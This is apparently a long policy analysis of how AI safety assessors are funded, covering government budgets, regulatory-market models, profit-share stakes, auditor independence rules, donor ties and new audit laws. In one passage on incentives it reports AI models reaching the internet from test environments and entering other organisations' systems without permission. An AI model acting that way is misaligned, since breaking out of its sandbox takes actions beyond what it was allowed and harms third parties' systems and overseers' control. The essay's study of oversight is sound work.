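The American government's aims are similarly divided. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the government made this pledge in July 2026, even though total federal research funding is due to fall in 2027. Kratsios, the administration's senior science official, is one of the two people Lutnick invited to help run CAISSI. Someone can sincerely want both rapid adoption and honest tests, but has to decide which matters more when a test result would slow adoption.

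Political interests can also make an assessor too harsh. A government might want a model to fail because it comes from a foreign rival, or from a domestic company that has quarrelled with the president. If Khanna is right about why Burns lost his job, hostility to one developer has already affected the centre's staffing. Because political pressure can push an assessor towards either harshness or leniency, its effect is harder for readers to correct for than that of fees, which push only towards leniency.

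### Pay and careers

CAISSI's budget of $10 million a year does not buy much expertise in this field. If, for illustration, a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, CAISSI could employ 40 of them and would have nothing left for computing. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $200 million a year in embedded assessment, twenty times CAISSI's budget.

Developers generally pay far more than governments, and they can offer shares. Many researchers join public institutes because they care about the work, but some will later want a better salary. An assessor who hopes to move to OpenAI in two years has a reason not to annoy it now, even though taxpayers pay her salary. Government funding was supposed to remove the incentive to please developers in order to earn future fees, but the prospect of a future salary gives her a similar incentive, even if the institute has none.

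Hiring assessors from AI developers also carries a risk. Bova and colleagues observe that the people best qualified to regulate an industry often come from it, and that shared backgrounds can lead to groupthink about which risks are serious. They add that a regulator that has come to serve its industry may be worse than none, since its approval reassures people who would otherwise act. But an institute that refused to hire from developers would have trouble finding people who know how frontier models are built. Burns had that experience and may have lost the post because of it.

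### Why public funding may still be best

A private assessor sees only what its contract allows, and the developer can decline to sign. A legislature can remove that choice by giving a public body the right to demand documents, test a product and keep it off the market. The Associated Press compares AI testing with the work of the American road safety regulator, which crashes cars into walls, shares the data with the public and sets national standards that every carmaker must meet. No fee could give a private assessor such powers. AISI and CAISI lack them too, so this argument mainly supports what governments could build and only partly supports the bodies they have now.

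A public assessor can also test models whose developers would never pay for an assessment, as CAISI has done with Chinese models. An assessor that depended on fees would have had no client for that work.

Security clearance is another advantage. Governments have information about hostile states, weapons and cyberattacks that they will not share with most private firms. Burnham told MPs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. An assessor who can read the details of such attacks can check whether a new model would make similar attacks easier. Governments can also clear staff at private assessors, but they decide who gets clearance and can withdraw it.

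Public assessors also answer to voters through elected politicians. When CAISI stopped publishing, members of Congress from both parties asked why. A private assessor that stopped publishing would not have to explain itself to them. In the British committee, the MP Liam Byrne raised Anthropic's redactions to an outside evaluator's report directly with the prime minister.

Accountability of this kind is slow. More than four months after Budd's letter, the Associated Press reported that the centre still did not publish and had no permanent leader. It also depends on legislators continuing to care about a very small office. Even so, the problems at CAISSI became public partly because politicians had a right to ask about them. The case for public funding is strongest where the law gives the assessor real powers and a duty to publish, and where ministers cannot quietly replace its head, but neither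 institute fully meets those conditions.

### Paying private assessors by result

Governments can also pay for assessment without employing the assessors. Bova and colleagues modelled a "regulatory market", in which a government sets safety targets, licenses private assessors and requires every AI company to use one. The assessors can penalise companies as well as report on them. The model has 50 assessors and 50 companies.

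1. The assessor decides whether to be careful or careless. A careful one spends more on tools and staff, so without government money it loses 1 unit. In the main example it catches a reckless company 60% of the time. A careless one breaks even and catches nobody.
2. The companies see which kind of assessor they face, then compete in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. In the example, skipping safety work makes a company 1.5 times as fast but carries a 60% risk of disaster.
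3. If the assessor catches a reckless company, it slows that company to half the speed of a safe one.
4. The government pays the assessor according to a rule that it announced beforehand.

A company can always be safe, always be reckless, or be safe only when its assessor is careful. Over many rounds, assessors copy higher-earning assessors and companies copy higher-earning companies, and occasionally one tries something new at random. Bova and colleagues calculate how much time the market spends in each combination of behaviours. The example lies in what they call the dilemma zone, their main interest, where society would be better off if companies were safe but each company gains by being reckless.

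Paying every assessor the same amount achieves nothing because, as with a fixed budget, careless assessors earn as much as careful ones. The government therefore needs a rule that treats them differently. A "bounty" incentive pays an assessor only when it catches a reckless company. A "vigilant" incentive pays every assessor but takes the money back from any that failed to catch recklessness. The table shows what each kind of assessor earns under the model's formulas when the payment is 1.2 units.

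| How companies behave | Bounty, careful assessor | Bounty, careless assessor | Vigilant, careful assessor | Vigilant, careless assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always reckless | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the assessor is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row matters most because companies in the dilemma zone learn to behave well when a careful assessor is watching. Under the bounty, that assessor then catches nobody and loses 1 unit, while a careless rival loses nothing. Assessors therefore stop investing in better tests, and the companies become reckless again.

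A bigger bounty does not solve this. With a bounty of 2 units, careful work would earn 0.2 units while companies stayed reckless, but it would lose 1 unit again once they reformed. The problem would also remain if assessors planned ahead instead of copying each other, because they would foresee that careful work would leave them no reckless companies to catch.

Under the vigilant rule, a careful assessor that deters recklessness keeps its payment and earns 0.2. A careless one loses the payment because the companies it oversees are reckless. Careful work pays when

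payment > k/(1 − m²)

where k is the extra cost of being careful and m is the chance that a careless assessor catches a reckless company anyway. The chance is squared because the assessor must catch both competing companies to keep the money. In the example k is 1 and m is 0, so any payment above 1 is enough. If careless assessors caught half of all reckless companies, the payment would have to exceed 1.33, since they would lose it less often.

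The other two rows show where the vigilant rule is weak. If companies become safe out of habit, a careless assessor earns 1.2 and a careful one only 0.2. Assessors then grow complacent, and companies become reckless again for a time. If companies are reckless whatever the assessor does, careful work makes a loss, which slows the move to a safer market. A payment above about 2.8 would make careful work profitable even in that case. Bova and colleagues advise against very high payments unless AI could do great harm to outsiders, because such payments would also make assessors strict where the risks are low and society would prefer faster progress.

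They also compared the market with a government that regulates companies directly. If the chance of detection was equal, the government deterred all recklessness in the dilemma zone, while the market did not. But the government also slowed companies down where the risks were low, and on balance the market did better. The comparison favours the government by assuming that its regulator always does careful work, with no budget fights or missing directors. However, the objection to a strict public regulator is much weaker if AI accidents would badly hurt people outside the company, because needless strictness then matters less.

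The model's largest omission is how the government learns that an assessor has missed something. The vigilant rule works only if the government finds out, and in the model it always does. If it discovered only one miss in five, then by the same arithmetic the payment would have to be more than five times the extra cost of careful work, and if it discovered one in twenty, more than twenty times. Bova and colleagues accept that the government would need to monitor AI companies itself. So even a government that relied on private assessors would need a body like AISI to check them, and that body would face the political pressures that come with an appropriation.

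The model also leaves out bribery and other collusion. Bova and colleagues expect AI companies to pay more to assessors that seem likely to favour them. If leniency earned an assessor an extra 0.5 units in fees, the government would have to pay more than 1.5 units to make careful work worthwhile. They think collusion would be harder in a market with many assessors than with a single public regulator, since a company would have to win over most of them. That argument is weaker when a company chooses its own assessor, because it then needs only one lenient assessor.

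Assessors in the model never accuse a safe company, but Bova and colleagues warn that a bounty could tempt real assessors to invent or exaggerate faults. Assessors might also refuse to join a market in which missing a single flaw could cost them the government's payment, especially when nobody yet knows what share of flaws a competent assessor should find.

Reputation can also act as a hidden bounty. An assessor that wins trust and contracts mainly by exposing unsafe companies has fewer results to show once those companies become safer.

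## Assessors with a stake in developers' profits

An assessor funded by a share of developers' profits would not need a legislature to renew its budget every year. But it would earn more when the companies it examines did well, and American regulators forbid company auditors to accept this kind of pay. The form of the profit share would determine how much it distorted an AI assessor's reports.

### Five kinds of stake

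The table shows what the holder of each kind of stake gains or loses from three events.

| Kind of stake | A favourable report | A late release | A later accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage of one developer's profit | More income if the report brings in customers | Less income this year | Less income, but only if the payments are still running |
| Percentage of the whole industry's profit | Little, if customers only switch between developers | Little, if rivals make the sales instead | A large loss if people turn against AI in general |
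| Shares in a developer | A higher share price at once | A lower share price | A loss of up to their whole value, unless the holder has sold |
| Fee that depends on approval | The whole fee | The fee arrives later | Nothing, unless the holder must repay the fee |
| Fee on deals the holder arranges | More deals, if the report reassures the partners | Little direct effect | Fewer deals in future |

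In the earlier invented example, an assessor with a 0.1% share of the developer's profit would gain $2 million by hiding the flaw if the share covered only this year, and $0.5 million if it had to keep the share for many years.

Suppose the assessor instead holds 0.1% of the whole industry's profit. A delay that costs the developer $2 billion might cost the industry only $0.5 billion, because customers who cannot get the delayed model may buy a rival's. Hiding the flaw would then earn the assessor $0.5 million, before counting the risk of an accident. If customers also switched to rivals after an accident, and the industry lost only $10 billion, the same 5% chance of an accident would cancel that gain exactly. If the accident frightened people away from AI and cost the industry $60 billion, hiding the flaw would cost the assessor $2.5 million on average.

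Pooling works less well when a finding affects every developer. An assessor that discovers a weakness in all the leading models, or wants a stricter test for all of them, cannot expect rivals to make up the lost sales.

The price of a developer's shares depends on what buyers expect it to earn, so in principle the price already reflects the risk of accidents. But buyers cannot account for a flaw that the assessor has hidden. If the assessor can sell soon after the release, it gets a good price and leaves the buyer with the risk. A vesting period makes the assessor wait years before selling, which gives it a long-term stake in the developer.

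A cap on payments can also help. Suppose the assessor receives 0.1% of the developer's profits, capped at $10 million a year, and the developer earns $20 billion. A delay that cut profits to $18 billion would not change the payment, so the assessor would have no financial reason to prevent it. An accident that wiped out the profits would end the payment. A low cap therefore removes the incentive to rush while keeping some incentive to prevent a disaster, but a cap higher than the assessor's uncapped share would have no effect.

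The fee that depends on approval is the most dangerous of the five. An extra $5 million for approving the model would outweigh the $4 million that the assessor in the example expects to lose through exposure. The developer could withhold the fee for five years and cancel it after an accident, but the assessor would still earn nothing by refusing approval.

### The case for a profit share

The best argument for a profit share is that an assessor's funding would grow with its workload. With 0.1% of developers' profits, an assessor would match CAISSI's $10 million budget once those profits reached $10 billion a year. At $100 billion, it would receive ten times as much without a vote in Congress. If a law or a permanent contract fixed the percentage, neither a minister nor a developer could cut the funding after an unwelcome report. Unlike a fixed budget, a share of profits over many years would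 also give the assessor a financial reason to look for flaws that could ruin the developer.

The income would be unsteady, though. Kalash (2026) points out in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that investors value many leading AI companies for their expected dominance, while the companies' present finances are uncertain. An assessor paid a percentage of profit would receive nothing in a year when the developer made a loss. The payments would also shrink after a serious accident, just when the assessor had most to investigate. The assessor could build up a reserve in profitable years, but only if those years came before the unprofitable ones.

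### The bans in financial auditing

Rule 2-01 of the SEC (2021), which regulates listed companies in the United States, bars auditors from having any direct financial interest in a client, or any indirect interest that is material, meaning large enough to matter. The ban covers the accounting firm, the people involved in the audit and their immediate families.

The SEC also treats an auditor as a direct investor in a client if the auditor invests in a company that isn't a diversified fund and that keeps 20% or more of its investments in the client. An auditor who inherits a client's shares has 30 days to get rid of them once she knows about them and has the right to sell.

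The rule also requires auditors to appear independent, so no one has to prove that an auditor's judgment has suffered. In explaining later amendments, the SEC quoted a 1984 Supreme Court opinion, which held that accurate accounts are not enough and that "the public must also perceive them as being accurate".

Auditors may not charge contingent fees either. *SEC Slams 'Contingent Fee' Loophole*, by Accounting Today (2004), explains that such fees create "a mutuality of interest" between auditor and client. The ban covers more than fees for a favourable audit. For example, an auditor may not charge a percentage of the tax a client saves, even though the audit opinion doesn't depend on that saving.

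Even a long-dated stake in an AI developer's profits gives an assessor no financial reason to care about harm that the developer never pays for. Supporters of profit shares might argue that such a stake would improve an auditor's work by making the auditor fear its client's collapse. This argument is weak in accounting because an auditor reports partly to people who are about to buy shares, and existing shareholders gain when new ones pay too much.

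The bans are also hard to enforce. The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) had to investigate itself after regulators found that staff in one office of a predecessor, Coopers & Lybrand, owned securities of 44 audit clients. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Probe of Leading Accounting Firm Finds Ethical Lapses*, the inquiry found more than 8,000 violations of the independence rules by 1,885 people, including 48% of the partners. The magazine CFO reported that these people or their relatives had investments in 2,159 of the firm's 3,170 clients registered with the SEC. Six of the 11 senior managers who oversaw the firm's independence programme had such investments.

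Some stakes were not personal choices. CBS News reported that, in an earlier settlement, the SEC alleged that Coopers & Lybrand's retirement plan had held securities of audit clients in 45 cases. GlobeSt's *SEC fines Pricewaterhouse Coopers 5m in Pinnacle and Avon violations* (2002) reports that PwC and Coopers & Lybrand also agreed on illegal contingent fees with 14 audit clients between 1996 and 2001.

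Yet CFO also reported that none of the violations the internal review found had compromised an audit. Many of the holders probably had little to do with the audits in question, and about half of the violations stemmed from the merger that created PwC. The case is good evidence that such stakes become widespread when nobody checks for them, but it does little to show that they change audit reports.

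### Do stakes change judgments?

The law forbids auditors to own shares in their clients, so researchers can seldom observe the effects of such ownership. In *Auditor Stock Ownership, Investment Returns, and Audit Quality*, Eugster, Kallunki and colleagues (2025) studied a fairly close case, the private share portfolios of Swedish auditors at the four largest accounting firms. Over half of these auditors owned shares in listed Swedish companies. The owners tended to write less cautious audit reports, and their clients were more likely to avoid reporting a loss.

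Most of these shares were not in the auditors' own clients, so a wish to protect their investments cannot be the main explanation. People who buy individual shares may be more comfortable with risk and bring that attitude to their work. This suggests that banning AI assessors from holding stakes in developers would not remove every difference between those who invest and those who don't.

Credit ratings provide better evidence about a conflict of interest, though the stake belonged to the assessor's owners rather than the assessor itself. From 2001 to 2010 two investors, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together owned about 23.5% of the rating agency Moody's. *Large shareholders and credit ratings* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2017) compared Moody's ratings with those of Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch. Moody's rated bonds more favorably when these two shareholders had important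 investments in the companies that issued them. It also downgraded such bonds an average of 71 days later than S&P did, according to the Financial Times.

A former Moody's director told Congress that the company's managers became more interested in revenue after it went public in 2000. That might have made Moody's more generous to every company it rated. But *Unveiling Rating Bias through Synthetic Controls*, a later study, compared the ratings of companies tied to Berkshire with an estimate of what they would have been without the stock market listing. It found that the actual ratings were higher and that the difference persisted.

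None of this shows that the shareholders asked for better ratings. Analysts at Moody's may have known who owned their employer and given better ratings without being asked. An AI assessor whose main backer owns part of a developer could face the same pressure, even if the backer never gives it instructions.

### The Windfall Clause

Some proposals would use part of developers' profits for public purposes. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues, 2020) proposes the best-known scheme, which is meant to spread the wealth from advanced AI. A developer would promise in advance to give away part of its profits if they became enormous. The suggested rates work like tax bands, with profits measured as a share of world economic output.

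| Part of the developer's yearly profit | Share it gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% of world output | Nothing |
| From 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| From 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a developer earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It gives away nothing from the first $268 billion it earns, $24 billion from the next band of earnings and $464 billion from the band above that, a total of about $488 billion.

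The money would go to a "distributor", which signs the contract with the developer and spends it on good causes or passes it on. An assessor could fit this definition, and O'Keefe and colleagues mention reducing harm from advanced AI as one possible goal. But the clause would be a poor source of income for an assessor. No company was profitable enough to owe anything when O'Keefe and colleagues wrote, and an assessor needs money before a developer becomes powerful enough to owe any.

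Once the money arrived, it would create a large conflict of interest. An assessor that received 1% of the payments would hold 0.2% of any profit in the 20% band, twice the stake in the invented example. A delay that cost the developer $2 billion would cost the assessor $4 million, as much as it expected to lose if someone exposed it for hiding a flaw. A delay would probably cost such a large developer much more than $2 billion.

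In some versions of the clause, a charity could hold bonds that turn into shares when profits pass a threshold, which would make it a part-owner of the developer. O'Keefe and colleagues also suggest tying payments to the developer's market value, which is harder to push down artificially than profits. They list safeguards against misuse of the money, such as written reasons for spending decisions and outside review. But they suggest giving developers some influence over the spending to encourage them to sign. That influence could suit a fund for the unemployed, but it would be a serious weakness in a fund that pays the developers' assessors.

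The recipient also affects how safely developers behave. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, modelled a race in which each company can cut safety to go faster. Companies care about losing to a rival, which they rate on a scale from 0 (as good as winning) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The less they mind losing, the more the leader can afford to spend on safety. The clause reduces how much they mind by multiplying the rating by

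(1 − w)/(1 − wd)

where w is the share of the prize that the winner gives away and d is how much the companies dislike the recipient, on the same scale.

In the model, a leader with a lead of 0.2 over companies that rate losing at 0.8 has a 25% chance of avoiding disaster, which is the lead divided by the rating. If the winner must give half of the prize to a recipient the companies like (d = 0.2), the chance rises to 45%. If they dislike the recipient (d = 0.8), it rises to only 30%. If they thought the recipient was as bad as a disaster, the requirement would have no effect.

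The model therefore favours recipients that developers like. Developers might not like an assessor known for delaying releases, and a developer that could choose among assessors would have a reason to name a friendly one in the contract.

### A matchmaker paid by the deal

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, proposes a regulator that would earn its money by helping developers cooperate. It would pair them so that they could share computing power, data or designs, and charge a fee for each deal. Cooperation makes both companies stronger, so they reach the point of release sooner and leave less time for safety research. The fee is a Pigouvian tax, meaning one that charges people for the harm their activity does to others. Its formula is

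fee = ae^(−aT) × X × 2(k − 1)/μ

Here a is the speed at which safety research reduces the risk, T is the number of years it has before release, and X is the damage from an unsafe release. The deal multiplies the two companies' combined value by k, μ is the yearly growth rate of that value, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. The last part of the formula is how much sooner the release happens because of the deal, and the first part converts that time into extra risk.

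Suppose, as an illustration, that a is 0.1, T is five years, μ is 40% a year, and the deal makes the companies 2% more valuable. The deal then brings the release forward by about five weeks and raises the chance of an unsafe release by 0.6 percentage points. If an unsafe release would do $1 trillion of damage, the fee is about $6 billion. Two companies worth $1 trillion together would gain $20 billion from the deal, so they would still want it.

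Somebody must estimate the damage before the matchmaker can set its fee. At $3 trillion, the fee would be $18 billion and the deal would go ahead. At $4 trillion, the fee would be $24 billion, but the companies would walk away and the matchmaker would collect nothing. A body that depends on fees therefore has an interest in choosing the lower estimate, even if the higher one is right and the companies should walk away. Kapelko acknowledges that there is no accepted way to measure either the damage or the effect of a deal on safety.

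Developers might also try to avoid the fee by arranging deals directly. Kapelko argues that this is expensive, because two rivals must find assets that fit together, agree who owns the results and check that neither cheats. Companies that bypassed the matchmaker would also lose access to its future deals. Even so, arranging one deal would probably cost far less than $6 billion.

The matchmaker would spend a small part of the money on its running costs and put the rest into a fund for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The participants, including the companies that pay the fee, would vote on its size, on grants and on who may join, and could delegate their votes to experts. Extra deals would not make the staff richer, but they would give them a bigger fund to distribute, and people who run institutions often like to see them grow.

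Even in Kapelko's own model, more deals do not always make the world safer, because some research meant for safety also makes AI more capable. When it does, a matchmaker that arranges very many deals speeds up the race more than it speeds up safety. In the stricter version of the model, once there are already many deals, quadrupling them would halve the time the fund needs to reach its safety goal, but would cut the time before developers race to release their models to about a quarter. Kapelko concludes that the only reliable remedy is to control which research gets the money. A matchmaker that also assessed developers would have to be willing to stop arranging deals, which would stop its own fund from growing.

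### Donors who own shares

The proposals above have not been implemented, but some assessors may already have an indirect stake through their donors. METR began to receive large institutional funding in 2024 through the Audacious Project, which brings donors together to support ambitious charitable work. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (METR, 2024) describes plans to use the money to test whether models can act autonomously. METR's other donors include foundations, pooled funds and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

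METR has become stricter about refusing developers' money. According to an earlier fundraising appeal in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI developers, excluding senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR now refuses these gifts, which makes sense because such employees often hold shares in the company that METR may have to criticise.

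According to the earlier appeal, METR needs so much money because it competes with AI developers for researchers, whose pay keeps rising. It therefore needs generous donors, and some of the people rich enough to help may have invested in AI. METR names its supporters in its funding statement but does not list their investments.

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that this is a pattern across the field. He mapped the links of the AI Evaluator Forum's members. Billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, the charities fund evaluators, and staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. One of his examples is Page Hedley, chief executive of the evaluator Guidelight, who previously worked for OpenAI and for Longview Philanthropy, a charity that supports AI safety work. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if oil investors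 funded the groups that inspected oil companies. He also asks whether such ties would pass METR's own test for conflicts, which is based on how much they would reduce a reasonable outsider's trust.

He expects the replies that some billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic have sold their shares. He answers that the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and that the public must be able to see the evaluators as independent.

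Selling the shares and putting the money into something unrelated ends the financial interest in the developer, though friendships and shared beliefs remain. Donating the shares to a charity does less. The donor can no longer spend the gains on themselves, but if the charity keeps the shares, its budget still rises and falls with the developer's value.

An assessor can have a hidden profit share if its funder owns a developer's shares. Suppose a charity's entire wealth is $1 billion of those shares, and it gives 1% of its wealth, $10 million, to an assessor each year. If a critical report cuts the share price by 10%, the next grant falls by $1 million even if the charity welcomes the report. That is well below the $4 million deterrent in the invented example. The assessor would face a greater temptation if it feared that a displeased charity would withdraw the whole $10 million.

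Bak-Coleman documents the links but does not show that they have changed any findings. METR judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk, which is some evidence that donors have not made METR timid. But donors can have influence without asking for anything, because they choose which assessors to fund and may prefer those with similar views of AI companies. Such assessors could be completely honest in their reports and still make the field as a whole more sympathetic to developers.

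### Developers and staff as investors

A developer can also invest in its assessor. In 2025 Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a start-up that makes tools for inspecting the inner workings of AI models. Goodfire did not get a share of Anthropic's profits, so it does not directly gain when Anthropic releases a model on time. But if Goodfire assessed Anthropic, it would be assessing one of its owners, and it might want that owner to invest again. In financial auditing, Rule 2-01 says that an auditor loses its independence if a client has made, or agreed to make, any direct investment in it.

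Some AI assessors have adopted similar limits voluntarily. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) sets out the policy of Apollo Research, which charges developers market rates for its work. Apollo Research refuses fees that depend on the outcome, and investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate. It also excludes anyone with a financial interest in a developer from that developer's evaluation. It still depends on its clients for fees, but it does not profit when their shares rise.

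An assessor's staff may have more at stake than the assessor itself. If a researcher holds $2 million of shares in a developer she used to work for, a report that cut their value by 10% would cost her $200,000, perhaps as much as a year's salary, but would cost her employer nothing. Brundage and colleagues propose a rule that would let her work on the audit but not lead it, whereas Apollo Research would exclude her completely. In accounting, a new auditor can solve this problem by selling the shares before the engagement starts, but shares in an unlisted company can be much harder to sell.

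### Governments as shareholders

If a government owned part of a developer, the two main sources of money compared here would overlap, because an assessor funded by appropriations would answer to one of the developer's shareholders. Kalash writes that OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the American government a 5% stake. The United States has already taken a stake in the chip maker Intel, and India may take one in the AI company Sarvam.

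Kalash sees a benefit in letting citizens share the gains from AI, especially when public money or computing power has helped a developer. But he warns that a state may be less willing to investigate a company it partly owns. Developers might give up a small stake because it is cheaper than strict regulation.

With the earlier invented numbers, a government with a 5% stake would gain an average of $25 million by letting a developer hide the flaw, while the expected damage to other people would be $5 billion, 200 times as much. A government that cared about its citizens would still want the assessor to report the flaw. The government also already takes a much larger share of profits through the 21% federal corporate tax, so a 5% stake would add fairly little to its existing financial interest.

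The political effects may be greater. Ministers can point to a rising share price before an election, while an accident may happen under their successors. If the state paid citizens a dividend from its AI shares, as Alaska pays residents from its resource fund, voters would also notice when a strict test reduced the payment.

Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, goes further and would welcome wide ownership by governments, charities and private investors around the world. He suggests that a single foreign country might own up to 20% of a leading developer. The developer's home government could also buy shares while setting safety standards and blocking unsafe products. Bostrom wants powerful people to have a personal reason to protect the company's property rights, which he thinks would make a seizure by the state less likely and might calm international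 rivalry. But their stake could also make them reluctant to hear bad news about the company. For example, if Britain owned 20% of an American developer, AISI would be testing one of the Treasury's largest investments.

Kalash proposes putting any shares in a separate public fund, away from the ministries that regulate or buy AI. The fund would have limited voting rights or none, and any directors it appointed would be independent people with a narrow financial role. This would prevent the official who oversees an assessor from also managing the investment, though a president or prime minister could still care about both.

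## The market for audits paid for by developers

A developer that submits to a detailed outside assessment usually chooses the assessor, settles the terms in a private contract and pays the fee if there is one. New American laws on AI auditing mostly keep this arrangement. How much the arrangement distorts reports depends partly on how easily a developer can find a more lenient assessor and on what it gains from a favourable report.

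### A few buyers and a few sellers

The market has few important buyers. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI promised in September 2026 to have outsiders check their safety controls, and few other American companies build comparably powerful models. The sellers are a few non-profits, some start-ups and Accenture.

Both sides have some power in a market this small. An assessor that loses a client cannot easily find another frontier developer. But a developer that needs a competent assessor quickly also has few to choose from, so a respected assessor can insist on good terms. The assessor loses that advantage if the developer can meet its obligations by hiring anyone who claims to be an auditor.

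Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually share non-public information under contracts written for each assessment, and that the public rarely sees the terms. Developers can strongly influence when such an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. Because the terms are rarely public, there is also no visible market price. Epoch AI, a research group that evaluates models, aims to charge companies at least as much as industry consultants would, and spends any profit on its own work. It also keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI shares, which gives it a stake in the industry's profits.

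People who rely on an assessment seldom pay for it. Once an assessor publishes a finding, customers, rivals and regulators can use it for free, so each has a reason to let someone else pay. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) therefore treats the testing of frontier models as a public good that governments should fund much as they fund national measurement laboratories. It adds that the market may pay expert evaluators less than their work is worth to society. Without public money or donations, the developer is often the only party that gains enough from a report to pay for it.

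### Who runs and funds the evaluations in system cards

The best overview of this market is *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. The researchers examined 75 public system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and known risks. They traced every evaluation cited in the cards to the organisation behind it and to that organisation's funders.

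Of the 519 evaluations mapped, 68% were internal. An outsider played the main part in the other 166 or so, roughly two per system card. The same outside evaluators appeared in several developers' system cards, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate.

A small set of charities, companies and governments funded much of this outside work. Some overlap would occur even if funders chose evaluators at random, because there are few funders and few evaluators. But the researchers found that the funding was significantly more concentrated than chance would produce.

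When two evaluators share a funder, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, and both could lose money if the funder changed its priorities. This concentration of funding may simply reflect how few donors took an interest in the field early on, and it doesn't show that any evaluation was biased.

The map can show only what evaluators and funders disclose, and developers decide which evaluations to cite, so a critical assessment that a developer kept confidential would be missing. Undisclosed payments from developers would make evaluators look more independent than they are, while undisclosed money from new donors would make funding look more concentrated than it is. The 68% is also a count of evaluations, so it gives a short automated test the same weight as months of expert work.

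Sometimes one organisation pays for an evaluation and another uses it. Founders Pledge, a charity that directs entrepreneurs' donations, describes grants for tests of how AI models manipulate people. One recipient, Apart Research, got $200,000 for a six-month project to produce tests for a regulator, the European Union's AI Office. The donors paying for these tests could decide not to fund the next set.

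### What makes developers buy audits

Recent incidents have made outside checks more attractive to developers. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta also disclosed testing incidents (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). OpenAI faces a class action over the incident at Hugging Face. Anthropic warned investors in its listing documents of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). A favourable outside report could help a developer reassure a court or investors.

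Investors may also use evaluations to decide where to put their money. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* lists benchmark scores, past incidents, sales and media coverage among the things that guide them. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that even evidence of dangerous abilities can help developers, because a model that is very good at hacking is clearly capable. Developers can promote such findings through their system cards and the access they give to evaluators.

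Laws can create demand for audits directly, by requiring them, or indirectly, by giving audited developers an advantage in court. Buyers value different qualities in an assessor depending on why they want the audit. A hospital that wants to know whether a model is safe will pay more for an accurate report, while a developer that needs a certificate to satisfy a rule will pay for any certificate the rule accepts, preferably one that is easy to get.

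### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the six companies signed on 29 September 2026, sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors each model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks, biology and chemistry.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that staff fix any problems.
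3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the external auditor, and ensures that the company acts on them.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable agreed with the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that by 31 December 2026 each company must hire an external auditor, form its internal safety team and announce a schedule for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must adopt minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold its first board review by then.

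Each company will write the standards that its controls must meet, and will hire its auditor a month before those standards are due. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards. An auditor can still criticise a weak standard, but it is easier to tell a client that it missed its standard than that it chose the wrong one.

The accord sets no date by which the auditors must finish, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract for a narrow review due in 2028. Good assessors might have some bargaining power with six companies looking for auditors in the same month, but the accord sets no test of competence that would force a company to hire one of them.

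Each company chooses its auditor and will presumably pay it. A company gains no legal benefit from approval and faces no penalty for refusing to take part. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found that the government had announced no means of enforcing it. The board committee will be the main reader of the auditor's work. Directors have good reasons to want the truth, since they may be held responsible for a disaster, but they also answer to shareholders who lose money when a release is late. The four layers Mascellino describes include no duty to publish the auditor's findings.

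### Laws and bills

Illinois has gone further than the accord. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes the state's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028. Because the duty falls on the developers, they will probably choose and pay the auditors. An audit will be worth at least as much to them as avoiding the consequences of breaking the law. The annual requirement creates steady work for assessors, which may draw new ones into the market.

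The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Developers who sign its safety chapter must have qualified independent outsiders evaluate their riskiest models. The developer appoints the evaluator and would normally pay for the evaluation. A developer can skip this step if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the developer has searched properly and found no qualified evaluator. The shortage of assessors could therefore excuse a developer from outside evaluation. Meta refused to sign the code in 2025, although it later joined the White House accord.

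In spring 2026 Connecticut created a pilot for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are licensed private certifiers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five. A certificate will help a developer in court but won't protect it completely. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea. Under a bill in Ohio, courts would presume that a developer certified by an IVO had taken reasonable care unless the person suing proved otherwise.

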